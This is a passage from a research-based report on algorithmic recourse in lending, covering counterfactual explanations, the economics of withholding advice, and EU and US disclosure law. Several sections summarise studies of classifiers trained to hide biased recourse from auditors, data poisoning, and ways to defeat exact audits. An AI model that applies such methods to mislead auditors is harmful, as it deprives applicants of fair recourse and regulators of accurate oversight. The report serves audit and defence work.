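| German Credit | DiCE | 6.31 | 6.81 | 3.38 | 2.0 |

Slack and colleagues report reductions of 1.8 to 20.1 times, but some of their German Credit figures do not match the averages printed above them. For the prototype method, they give a gap of 0.06 between women and men, but the averages differ by 3.47. An auditor would notice a gap of 3.47, although it would seem to favour women. The German Credit averages also come from few people, because they include only the applicants the model refused, from a test set of 200.

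The factor of 20 is by far the largest, partly because the manipulation made the official advice worse. On an ordinary network trained on Communities and Crime, following the advice from Wachter's method took an average effort of 22.70 for the disadvantaged group and 19.11 for the favoured group. The manipulated network closed this gap by raising both figures to about 35. The secret advice therefore took about one-eleventh of the effort that the favoured group would have needed with an ordinary network. With DiCE, it took only 20 per cent less effort, at 9.57 compared with 11.90. The same secret change did not make Wachter's advice easier to follow on the ordinary network, which shows that training had created the easier path.

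The manipulated networks were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones. Their accuracy was between 77.9 and 81.1 per cent on Communities and Crime, compared with 81.2 per cent for the ordinary network, and between 69.0 and 72.0 per cent on German Credit, compared with 71.1 per cent. The secret changes were also fairly small. For Wachter's method on Communities and Crime, they added up to 0.8 standard deviations across all the inputs.

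The easier advice did not look suspicious either. Slack and colleagues measured how far each recommended record was from real approved cases. The advice found after the secret change was unrealistic less often than the advice found without it, so an auditor looking for unrealistic recommendations would probably miss the manipulation.

### Three defences and their costs

Slack and colleagues tested three ways to weaken the manipulation, mainly with Wachter's method on Communities and Crime. The first was to start the search from a different point. Starting from the average of the approved cases hardly helped, as the ordinary advice still required 16.9 times as much change as the secret advice. A random starting point reduced this ratio to 4.3. Starting from the person's own record with random noise added worked best, reducing the ratio to 1.2, but accuracy fell to 75.3 per cent.

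Adding noise to the search would not lower the accuracy of an honest organisation's model, because the search runs after the model is trained. The lower accuracy must therefore come from training a new manipulated network against the noisy search. The noise also reduced the size of the changes that the official advice required, from 35.68 to 11.7 for the disadvantaged group.

Noise was less reliable on German Credit. Judging by the average costs, the favoured group's secret advice was still about 1.4 times easier to follow with Wachter's method and with prototypes. With the method that favours few changes, it was 2.6 times easier, compared with 2.1 times without noise. Random starting points also let the organisation rerun the search until it likes the result, as it can with LIME.

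The second defence was to let the search change fewer inputs. Slack and colleagues excluded ten randomly chosen inputs at a time, until the search could change only 59 of the 99. The manipulation became less effective and accuracy barely changed. However, applicants may lose their easiest real path if it involves an input the search can no longer change. Limiting the inputs is also not enough protection by itself, because the German Credit search could change only seven and the manipulation still worked.

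The third was to use a smaller network, which has less capacity for hidden dips. Cutting the parameters to a quarter reduced the advantage substantially, but also lowered accuracy from 80 to 72 per cent. (According to a figure caption in the paper, smaller models hide bias better, which contradicts both the text and this explanation.) An honest organisation might well lose a similar amount of accuracy, so this defence has a bigger drawback than adding noise.

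### Other models and other searches

These experiments used only neural networks, but many lenders use models made of decision trees. A tree's score changes in jumps, so this kind of search has no slope to follow. The two main datasets are small, although the manipulation also worked with DiCE on about 33,000 records from Adult Income, where the changes required by the secret advice were 2.1 times smaller.

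The organisation also had to know the auditor's search method in advance. Slack and colleagues consider this realistic because auditors often publish their tests, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does for toxicity. They leave open whether a model built to exploit one search method would also mislead an auditor who used another.

A later experiment tested more kinds of model and used a different manipulation. In *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024) added misleading cases to the training data to make recourse harder. They tested neural networks, random forests and linear support vector machines, which separate approvals from refusals with a straight boundary. They used four methods to search for recourse advice, including one that returns the nearest approved person in the data. When they targeted one group, the gap in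 difficulty between groups grew in 35 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and search method, though sometimes by very little.

Standard programs for finding unusual records did not reliably detect the added cases. However, Artelt and colleagues needed many of them, between 10 and 50 per cent depending on the search method. They also did not try to hide the wider gap, so an auditor could see it by comparing average costs. The experiment shows that an organisation can influence recourse costs in models other than neural networks, but not that it can make unequal costs look equal.

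An organisation might be able to change the gap between groups by choosing the search method, without manipulating anything. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (Cavus and Yardimci, 2026) compared three search methods on five datasets with ordinary models. A method that returned the nearest real approved case produced significantly larger gaps against disadvantaged groups, while one that kept many candidate answers and gradually improved them produced almost none. Cavus and Yardimci suggest that the first method penalises groups with few approved cases nearby. They counted only gaps that hurt the disadvantaged group, so a result near zero could hide a gap in the other direction. Their German Credit results also come from only 36 refused people.

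They found no significant difference between types of model, but the result for distance was close to significance (p = 0.058), and five datasets are too few to rule out a difference. Making approval rates more equal did not necessarily make recourse more equal. One common correction, which gives some training cases more weight, increased the average distance gap from 0.0076 to 0.0121. An auditor therefore has to measure recourse separately from approval rates, and the choice of search method can affect the result even if nobody is trying to deceive.

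### Would a guaranteed nearest answer solve the problem?

Some programs prove that no closer permitted record would win approval. If an auditor used such an exact search, the manipulation by Slack and colleagues would fail. Write $\delta$ for the secret change. The advice found from the changed record is one of the answers available to the applicant, so the nearest answer $x^*$ cannot cost more:

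$$d(x, x^*) \le d\bigl(x, A(x+\delta)\bigr)$$

This holds as long as both searches use the same distance measure and are allowed to change the same inputs. In the Communities and Crime example, an exact search on the favoured group's true records would therefore find changes with an average distance of at most 1.76, instead of 35.31.

Slack and colleagues do not report what happens when the same secret change is made to the disadvantaged group's records. If that group's nearest answers are hard to achieve, an exact search would reveal the gap between the groups. If they are easy, both groups have an easy path and the organisation is telling only one of them about it. The audit would then find equally easy paths for both groups, but the auditor could compare them with the advice in the letters and see that one group was being told to do more than necessary.

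Exact search also makes the distance to the nearest approved case more stable. Leofante and Potyka (2023) prove in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* that this distance differs between two refused people by no more than the distance between them. In the loan example, someone who wants 24 months is three months from the nearest approved term, and someone who wants 25 is two months from it.

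The advice itself can still change abruptly. Someone who wants 19 months is closest to 12, and someone who wants 20 is closest to 27, so both would have to change their plans by seven months, but in opposite directions. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that, for some models, no method that gives each person a single explanation can always point to a change that works and also vary smoothly from person to person.

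Leofante and Potyka propose giving each applicant several different answers. Their method looks for approved people in the data who are close to the applicant but differ from one another, then moves each answer as close to the applicant as the model allows. They made small random changes to people's records and compared the advice before and after. Their lists of answers changed less than DiCE's, and the answers were closer to the applicant. On diabetes data, for instance, the average distance between the old and new lists was 0.21, compared with 0.33 for DiCE. They did not test a model built to deceive, but their search starts from real approved cases and does not follow the slope around the applicant, so hidden dips there should affect it less.

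### How practical is exact search?

For models made of decision trees, exact search is becoming practical. A tree checks only whether an input is above or below certain thresholds, so the model treats all values between two neighbouring thresholds alike. This leaves the program a finite number of combinations to check, and it can rule out large groups of them at once. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) compares several exact methods on ten datasets. It notes that approximate searches can recommend changes more than ten times larger than necessary, and that these errors may affect some people much more than others. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) describes a way to prepare a tree-based model in advance so that each exact answer can be found almost immediately.

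Neural networks are harder for exact methods to handle. In the common type that these methods handle best, each internal unit is either on or off, and the network is linear for any fixed pattern of units. The number of possible patterns doubles with every unit added. In *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020) found nearest answers for networks with two layers of ten units faster than DiCE did. With deeper networks, rounding problems in the solver sometimes kept their programs from finding an answer or made the answer farther away than it should have been.

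In *DASH*, Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) ran an exact program under a time limit on larger networks, with 2 to 32 layers of 64 units each. It proved it had found the nearest answer in only 3,448 of 9,000 cases. Their approximate method, also called DASH, explores many directions at once. In 82.7 per cent of those 3,448 cases, it came within 1 per cent of the nearest distance, and its median search time over all the cases was 0.06 seconds. A search like this would be harder to trap in one dip, but it doesn't guarantee finding the nearest answer, and Pal and colleagues did not test it on manipulated models.

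The networks that Slack and colleagues manipulated would be especially hard to check. They had four layers of 200 units whose outputs vary smoothly instead of switching on and off, so an exact program would need an approximation or a harder kind of calculation. An organisation could therefore defeat an exact audit by choosing a model too complex for it. A regulator could respond by requiring lenders to use models for which an auditor can find the nearest answer.

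Even an exact search finds the nearest change that would reverse the decision only by the chosen distance measure and among the inputs it may alter. If the organisation sets both, the advice given to two groups can be equally distant by that measure while one group faces changes that are much harder to make. The auditor would also have to see the letters sent to applicants, because the organisation could run an exact search for the audit and send applicants different advice.

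## Why might an organisation withhold recourse or steer it?

An organisation might withhold recourse because the advice would also help dishonest applicants, or because the organisation would lose money even on people who followed it. It might also steer recourse towards the change that suits it best. It can do both without saying anything false. If the bank in the loan example recommends only a higher income and leaves out the postcode, an applicant who was about to move house anyway won't learn of the easier route, and one who suspects discrimination won't have the evidence for a complaint.

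### The power to choose the advice

Barocas and colleagues use interest rates to show how much power a partial explanation gives the organisation. A lender sets a rate as well as approving or refusing the loan, so it has to base its advice on a particular rate. It could let the applicant choose that rate, choose the one it thinks is right for them, or choose the one that earns the lender the most. A borrower who learns that a higher income would get her a loan may not realise that the loan would be expensive, and that paying down her debts might have got her a cheaper one.

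The lender can also leave out what the applicant must keep the same. If it advises a higher income without mentioning length of employment, an applicant may take a better-paid job, lose the benefit of their years in the old one, and be rejected again.

Sending every applicant a long list of options would reduce this power, but it could reveal enough to reconstruct the model, so lenders with trade secrets are unlikely to agree. Barocas and colleagues suggest that lenders should at least disclose how they generate their explanations. They also think it is worth exploring whether lenders should have a fiduciary duty, which is the legal obligation a lawyer has to act in a client's best interests. Such a duty would prevent lenders from choosing the rate that is most profitable for them. But a lender can't know which change is easiest for a particular person without learning about their health,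 family and plans, and the researchers consider that intrusion a harm in itself.

### When advice helps imitators

*To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) explains why a bank might give no advice. In its model, the bank gains 1 when a borrower repays and loses 1 when a borrower defaults. A refused applicant can improve, for example by paying off debt, or copy, which means falsely reporting the details of someone the bank would approve. Improving makes repayment more likely and copying does not, but the bank sees only the reported details. Approval is worth 1 to the applicant, who takes the cheaper option if it costs less than 1 and otherwise does nothing.

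Imitators need a successful profile to copy. In the model, approved applicants and those who receive advice each have a fixed chance of making such a profile public, for instance on an online forum. Profiles based on advice are especially useful to imitators because they lie just inside the approval line, close to the records of many refused people.

Each extra approval changes the bank's expected result by

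$$\Delta = 2P - 1$$

where $P$ is the probability that the person repays. For someone who improved, $P$ depends on the new record. For an imitator, it depends on the true one. Suppose that improving raises an applicant's chance of repaying from 30 to 70 per cent. Every improver then adds 0.4 to the bank's result and every imitator subtracts 0.4. If one piece of advice produces one improver and two imitators, the bank loses 0.4 overall and does better by staying silent, even if the person who asked was honest and would have followed the advice.

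Honest applicants are then worse off because of other people's dishonesty. Chen and colleagues measure this harm as the extra effort that refused people need when they don't know the easiest route. Suppose the pass mark is a score of 600, but the lowest publicly known passing score is 640. Everyone who wants to be sure of passing has to gain 40 points more than necessary. The measure is rough because it counts the extra effort of every refused applicant, including those who would have copied.

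The experiments used Adult Income, German Credit and a dataset of law students, with 100 runs for each and a 70 per cent chance that a profile became public. As the bank advised a larger share of refused applicants, a smaller share improved and a larger share copied. How many people improved and how much extra effort they needed also differed by race, sex and age.

However, the experiments used random numbers for how hard it was to improve or copy, so they show that withholding can be rational but not how often it would be. A lender that checks payslips and credit files makes copying harder. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bank might limit its advice to people whose details are hard to fake. A lender that says it withholds advice for fear of gaming should therefore be able to say which inputs it can't verify.

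Chen and colleagues propose a subsidy, in which a government or other third party pays part of the cost of improving. Suppose improving costs an applicant 0.8 and copying costs 0.5, so the applicant copies. If a subsidy covers half the cost of improving, the applicant's cost falls to 0.4 and they improve instead, which turns the bank's loss of 0.4 into a gain of 0.4. In the experiments, nearly everyone improved once improvement was almost free. Large subsidies narrowed the gaps between groups, but small ones sometimes widened them, because they changed the behaviour only of people whose costs were already low, mostly in the advantaged group. Chen and colleagues prefer subsidies to fines for copying, because fines require checks that can wrongly punish honest people. They leave open whether the benefits of subsidies would justify the expense.

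### Advice as persuasion

Some organisations instead want applicants to act, and can prompt more action by revealing only part of what they know. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2021) analyses this as Bayesian persuasion, a game between someone with private information and someone who has to act. The informed party announces in advance a rule for what it will recommend in each situation. The other party uses the rule and the recommendation to work out how likely each situation is, then does whatever serves them best.

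In their main example, an applicant can pay off a debt to raise their credit score but doesn't know the pass mark. Paying may tip the decision, or it may make no difference because the score is too low or already high enough. The bank knows which is true and wants the debt paid in any case. It always recommends payment when payment would tip the decision. It also recommends payment some of the time when it would make no difference, and rational applicants will still follow the advice if the probability of this is no higher than

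$$q = \frac{m\,(2-c)}{c\,(1-m)}$$

up to a maximum of 1. Here $m$ is the probability that paying would tip the decision, $c$ is what paying costs the applicant, and 2 is the difference in value between approval (+1) and refusal (−1).

If $m$ is 0.2 and $c$ is 0.8, then $q$ is 0.375. The bank recommends payment to half of all applicants (0.2 + 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.5), and they all pay. If it published the pass mark, only the 20 per cent for whom payment mattered would pay. If it gave no information, nobody would pay, because a one-in-five chance of gaining 2 is not worth 0.8.

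Harris and colleagues say that persuasion never leaves either side worse off in expectation. For applicants this is true in comparison with silence, but not in comparison with full disclosure. In the example, 60 per cent of the people who pay do so without affecting the decision, and their wasted effort exactly cancels the gains of the other 40 per cent. The average applicant ends up no better off than under silence, whereas publishing the pass mark would have been worth 0.24 to each applicant on average. With $q$ at 0.2 instead, both sides would do better than under silence, so applicants can gain from partial disclosure. But the bank has no reason to choose the lower figure. (Harris and colleagues do assume that paying off debt is good for the applicant in other ways, which would make the effort less of a waste.)

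The bank can persuade applicants only if they trust it to follow the rule it announced. If the rule were not binding, the bank would be tempted to recommend payment to everybody. The recommendation would then carry no information, and applicants would ignore it. A bank that wants people to follow its advice therefore has its own reason to let an auditor check how it gives that advice.

Harris and colleagues also ran simulations based on 9,282 customers with home equity credit, using four of their recorded features and a set of invented actions. In every case, the lender gained at least as much from persuasion as from silence or full disclosure, though these results don't measure the applicants' gains. The lender's advantage from persuasion was larger when applicants knew less about the model, which gives such a lender a reason to keep its model obscure.

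They give their advice before the decision and promise nothing. If a bank told a refused applicant "you would have been approved if you had paid off this debt", when paying it off would have made no difference, the bank would be lying.

### Who gets an offer?

Olckers and Walsh (2023), in *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse*, ask when a lender gains from offering recourse. In their model, the lender guarantees a loan to anyone who meets its requirement. They compare this with Path to Apple Card, a programme that gives some, but not all, rejected applicants for Apple's credit card a list of steps to complete. One applicant reported having to pay off an old card and cut credit card debt from over $4,000 to under $670 in four months. Apple announced in January 2024 that it had approved more than 200,000 people through the programme.

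In the model, the lender knows only the probability $p$ that an applicant would be profitable. Its expected gain from an offer with requirement $r$ is

$$U = p\,q_H\,(a_H + \delta r) + (1-p)\,q_L\,(-a_L + \delta r)$$

Here $a_H$ is the gain from a profitable customer and $a_L$ is the loss from an unprofitable one. $q_H$ and $q_L$ are the chances that each kind of applicant completes the requirement, and $\delta r$ is the extra value that completion creates, for instance by reducing the customer's debt. Profitable applicants find the requirement no harder on average than unprofitable ones, and usually easier, so it also helps the organisation tell them apart.

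Olckers and Walsh work through an example in which the lender gains 1 or loses 1.5. Without recourse, it accepts everyone with a $p$ of at least 0.6. With recourse, its best policy has three bands:

| Probability of being profitable | Without recourse | With recourse |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.362 | reject | reject |
| 0.362 to 0.6 | reject | offer recourse |
| 0.6 to 0.661 | accept | offer recourse |
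| 0.661 and above | accept | accept |

Applicants in the second row gain a chance of approval, while those in the third row must now meet a requirement for an approval they would otherwise have received without one. By the example's figures, only about 27 per cent of applicants at the top of the third row would complete the requirement. The lender still prefers this to accepting them all, because it avoids some losses and gets better customers. People in the lowest band get no offer, since the lender would expect to lose money on them even with the toughest requirement available.

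Making recourse more productive does not always help applicants either. In this example, when $\delta$ rises, the lender sets a harder requirement for an applicant with a $p$ of 0.65.

The two economic accounts describe different harms. In the persuasion model, applicants waste effort because the bank hides the pass mark. Olckers and Walsh's applicants can see exactly what they have to do, but those in the third row can't see that the lender would have accepted them if it had no recourse programme. A regulator who looked only at rejected people with new offers would miss this harm. Both results are theoretical. Path to Apple Card shows that lenders do make conditional offers, but it doesn't show that any participants would otherwise have got the card outright.

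### Following the advice and failing anyway

Even an honest organisation can give advice that no longer works by the time the applicant has followed it. In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) studies recourse when places are limited. Suppose a bank has 40 loans for 100 applicants. It tells 30 of the refused applicants how to reach the current cutoff, and all of them do it. The 40 people who got loans before still score above that cutoff, so they get the loans again and the 30 are refused despite their effort. The score needed to get a loan has risen even though the scoring formula hasn't changed.

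Jabbari tested this on four real datasets and two simulated populations. Advice aimed at the old cutoff took effort to follow but left people barely more likely to be accepted than those who did nothing. His alternative is to predict the new cutoff, set higher targets and, in one version, advise only some of the people who could reach them. Higher targets worked better but required more effort. On the largest dataset, raising the limit on each person's effort from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the share of initially refused people who were accepted from 9.6 to 51.4 per cent, and their average effort from 0.05 to 1.11.

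Withholding advice can therefore spare people wasted effort. In one simulated population, Jabbari extended advice from selected people to everyone who could reach the target. Acceptance rose only from 13.9 to 14.4 per cent, while the effort spent on failed attempts more than doubled. But this well-meant selection was unequal. On the Adult Income dataset, the policy advised about 84 per cent of eligible men and 67 per cent of eligible women, and raised acceptance rates by about 23 percentage points for the men and 11 for the women. The policy was based only on total effort and total acceptance, with no term for equality.

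An applicant also can't tell from a letter whether a high target is a sensible allowance for competition or an excessive demand. That would require access to the model and some forecast of how many others will follow similar advice.

Competition among applicants can make recourse advice fail even when there are enough places overall. Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, consider several lenders with limited capacity. If three refused applicants learn that lender A is their easiest route, and A has one place, two of them will fail there, although lender B may have room. Khotanlou and colleagues show how a central planner could match applicants to lenders, or move capacity between them, to keep the total cost low. Rival banks have no such planner, and in the model they have no preferences about whom to accept.

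Advice can also make the model that produced it less accurate. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their scores. Their scores improve but their ability to repay does not, so the model becomes less accurate, the lender retrains it, and the old advice stops working. Avasarala and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people's responses are not too strong. A stable model is one that retraining would reproduce after people had responded to it. They also find that a lender can reduce the incentive to game the model by taking account of which changes improve repayment. Its advice should then last longer, although an outside shock such as a recession could still force a change.

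### Broken promise or ordinary change?

Whether an organisation breaks a promise by changing its model depends partly on what its advice promised. Wachter and colleagues describe counterfactuals as advice "based on the current decision-making model". Taken literally, such advice remains true even if the bank later changes its model, but few applicants would spend a year raising their income if they understood it that way. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues therefore want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the credit even if the model has since changed.

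An auditor could find out why most advice failed if the bank had to keep its old models, its old cutoffs and copies of its letters. The auditor would run the applicant's new record through the old model. If the old model approves it, the advice was sound and the bank has since changed its model or cutoff. If the old model refuses it, the auditor can test the original record with only the recommended changes. If the old model approves that version, something else about the applicant has changed, such as time in a job. If it refuses that version too, the advice was already wrong when the bank gave it.

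A change of model or cutoff is ordinary if the bank made it for an independent reason, such as rising defaults, and could not have expected it when it wrote the letter. It looks more like bad faith if the bank had already scheduled the change, or knew from earlier rounds that people who followed this advice were rarely accepted. Given Jabbari's results, ignorance is a weaker excuse for a lender with a fixed number of loans, because it can predict that its own advice will raise the cutoff.

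### Would a binding commitment help?

If the bank committed to honouring its advice for a fixed period, much of this uncertainty would be removed. The applicant would have to show only that they had made the changes in time, not what the bank knew or intended. The period would need to suit the advice, since six months is long enough to pay off a small debt but not to complete another year in the same job.

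The burden of keeping the commitment might fall on other applicants rather than the bank. If the bank with 40 loans honours its advice to all 30 people, it has only ten loans left for 40 applicants with higher scores, unless it lends more than it planned. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) considers a weaker arrangement, in which an institution keeps some of its commitments and drops others when circumstances change. Its rule for choosing which to keep would have to be systematic, free of morally arbitrary distinctions, and either public or open to independent audit. This arrangement would let the institution balance its duty to keep its word against the benefits of new lending. However, applicants often couldn't know before they start whether the institution would keep its commitment to them, which is what they most need to know.

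A lender could respond to a strict commitment by giving less advice or setting harder targets. Olckers and Walsh similarly worry that if recourse were compulsory, firms might tighten their initial screening or shift costs elsewhere. Nobody has yet tested either rule on real lenders. A fixed-period commitment seems most practical where the lender has no strict limit on the number of loans and the main risk to applicants is a routine update of the model. The lender could then apply the old model to the few people who hold an unexpired letter. However, it could still choose which advice to put in that letter, so it could honour every promise about income without mentioning the postcode.

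## What does the law require, and have organisations fallen short?

European and American law both forbid organisations from giving false reasons for refusing credit. Neither prescribes a method of explanation, and both leave them some freedom to choose among true reasons. Regulators and researchers have found organisations giving reasons that appear to be wrong or incomplete. But nobody seems to have publicly proved that an organisation deliberately manipulated a feature attribution or its recourse advice.

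### The right to an explanation in European data protection law

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to ask an organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. The right applies at least to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of an online credit application. It helps people use their rights under Article 22 to ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

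In the leading case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The agency told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But the score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, so it could hardly explain the refusal.

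An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The agency added nothing, and the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that CK already had what she was entitled to. She went back to court, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court thought the right would be worthless without a check like this, because any organisation could send incorrect information.

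The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise, easy to understand and clear about which of her data the agency used. The agency cannot satisfy this duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, and it cannot refuse on the grounds that its system is too complicated. If the Vienna court confirmed that the real assessment differed from the one the agency had described, the agency would have to explain the difference.

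The word "actually" matters for several of the manipulations in earlier sections. A bank that sent applicants a fairer surrogate, or SHAP values reflecting a harmless rule that its model used only on artificial cases, would be describing a procedure it had not applied to them. But the judgment allows simplification, and it gives no minimum fidelity or other measure of how far a simple account may depart from the model.

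The Court also said that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. The Court did not say who should choose the counterfactual, whether it had to be the nearest one, or whether an organisation had to honour it later. The judgment concerns an explanation of a past decision, so an applicant could not rely on it alone to enforce recourse advice.

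The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release about the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), does not bind the Court, but it describes the duty slightly more broadly. It says that applicants must be able to understand both which of their data the organisation used and how it used them. The corresponding passage in the English text of the judgment mentions only which data were used, though an explanation of the "procedure and principles" would normally cover both.

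### Who can check the explanation?

The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to check the explanation herself. The Court of Justice did not adopt that test. It noted that she had a separate right to see her personal data and make sure they were correct. But an applicant can confirm every fact in her file without learning whether the model used those facts as the organisation claims.

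An organisation that withholds information to protect trade secrets, or the privacy of other people whose data would help to verify the explanation, must give that information to a supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not permit such a general exclusion.

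The GDPR also empowers supervisory authorities to demand all the personal data and other information they need, and binds their staff to secrecy. An authority could use these powers to run the model on the applicant's record. But the applicant has to rely on the authority to do this, and CK's experience suggests that it can take a long time. The Court's ruling came more than five years after the Austrian decision in her favour, and the Vienna court still had to apply it.

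Another limit of the GDPR right is that it is clearest when a computer decides alone. If a bank employee genuinely reviews the score and makes the decision, the bank can argue that Article 22 does not apply. But an organisation can't always avoid the duty by buying the score from another company. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

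### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation, which applies even when a person helped make the decision. Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those for hiring and for assessing people's credit. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken".

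It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The EU postponed much of the AI Act shortly before it was due to take effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the date for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

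The postponed rules are in Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* shows, and the amendment does not change it. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the American law firm Steptoe, obligations keep their starting dates unless the amendment specifically addresses them. On this reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

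Yet Article 86 may have no systems to apply to. The rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in Chapter III, so the EU has postponed it too. Under the amending regulation, the Act also applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service when Chapter III takes effect only if the design of those systems changes significantly from then on. Chapter III takes effect for Annex III systems in December 2027, so this condition covers every such system in use in December 2026. Taken literally, this means that a bank would owe no explanation under Article 86 for its present scoring model unless it significantly changed the model's design after December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring their systems into line.

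An applicant could reply that the legislators postponed the technical duties of Chapter III but not the remedy in Article 86, and that Annex III describes credit scoring clearly enough without the classification rule. Until a court decides the question, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request about an automated refusal. Article 86 would most help people refused after a real human review, but they may have to wait.

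### What American lenders must disclose

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. The reasons must be specific and indicate the principal grounds for the refusal. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation to show that a lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or fell short of the lender's internal standards. ECOA covers only credit, so it gives a rejected job applicant no right to an explanation.

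*Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not omit any principal reason. The lender must name the real factor even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repayment, and the commentary gives the age of a car as an example. A lender therefore can't replace an odd-looking reason with a more intuitive one, such as low income.

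The lender also has to explain its own decision. If it refuses someone partly because of an outside credit score, listing what lowered that score does not satisfy ECOA. If a single fact, such as a past bankruptcy, triggered an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact rather than cite a general score.

But the explanation can be very short. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough, without adding that the period was too short. Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons, although according to the CFPB commentary, more than four are unlikely to help. The bank in the loan example could write "income and postcode" without revealing which districts it penalised or what the applicant could change. So the regulation requires something closer to a short feature attribution than to recourse advice.

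### How a lender may choose the principal reasons

The commentary does not require any single method for selecting reasons. It allows the lender to compare the applicant with either of the groups mentioned earlier, people at or slightly above the pass mark or all applicants. The reasons are then the factors on which the applicant scores furthest below the group's average. The lender may calculate these averages from data it collected while developing the system or while using it.

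In the loan example, the refused applicant gets 0 for income and −0.4 for postcode. The table shows how far the applicant falls below four averages. As before, half the people in the data have high incomes. A quarter live in marked districts in every row except the last.

| Comparison group | Shortfall on income | Shortfall on postcode |
|---|---|---|
| People exactly at the pass mark of 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
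| People who scored 0 or 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| All applicants in the development data | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| All recent applicants, three quarters of them from marked districts | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The postcode is the only reason in the first row and the weaker of two reasons in the last. A bank that preferred not to mention postcodes would therefore choose the last comparison and could argue that income was the single principal reason. A cautious bank would list both factors, which is easy with two inputs. But with a hundred inputs and space for four reasons, the choice of comparison group can determine whether a factor the bank would rather not mention appears at all.

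Under the CFPB commentary, a lender may use another method only if its results are substantially similar to those of one of the two methods described. This would probably exclude SHAP values based on a sample that the lender had selected to hide a factor, because they would not resemble the results of either method. However, the commentary does not specify how similar the results must be. The two methods also suit a traditional scorecard, in which each factor earns separate points. A complex model has no such points, so the lender first needs a method like SHAP to create them, and must again make choices about missing inputs and reference data.

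### The withdrawn guidance on algorithms

The consumer bureau had issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the 2022 circular said that a lender could not excuse a breach by arguing that its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. The 2023 circular dealt with the sample letters attached to Regulation B, which contain a checklist of common reasons. It said that a lender could not rely on the checklist if none of those reasons specifically and accurately described why it had refused the applicant.

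The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents withdrawn in a single notice, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*. In the notice, the bureau said that its policy was now to avoid issuing guidance and that it would consider reinstating some documents. It did not dispute the content of any of the 67.

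The withdrawal leaves a lender's duties largely unchanged. ECOA and Regulation B still require specific reasons, and the commentary on accuracy makes no exception for complex models. The withdrawal removed a federal statement that applied those rules directly to AI. Lenders may now think federal enforcement is less likely, but states can bring cases too.

### The settlement with Earnest

Two months later, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Some of the allegations were that Earnest's refusal letters gave inaccurate reasons. Earnest denied all the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

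According to the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, employees who refused an applicant manually had to choose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Various versions of the menu left out some of the educational inputs that Earnest's models used, including the type of degree, the rank of the applicant's school and the school's cohort default rate (the average rate at which people from that school default on their loans). If the real reason was missing, the employee chose another.

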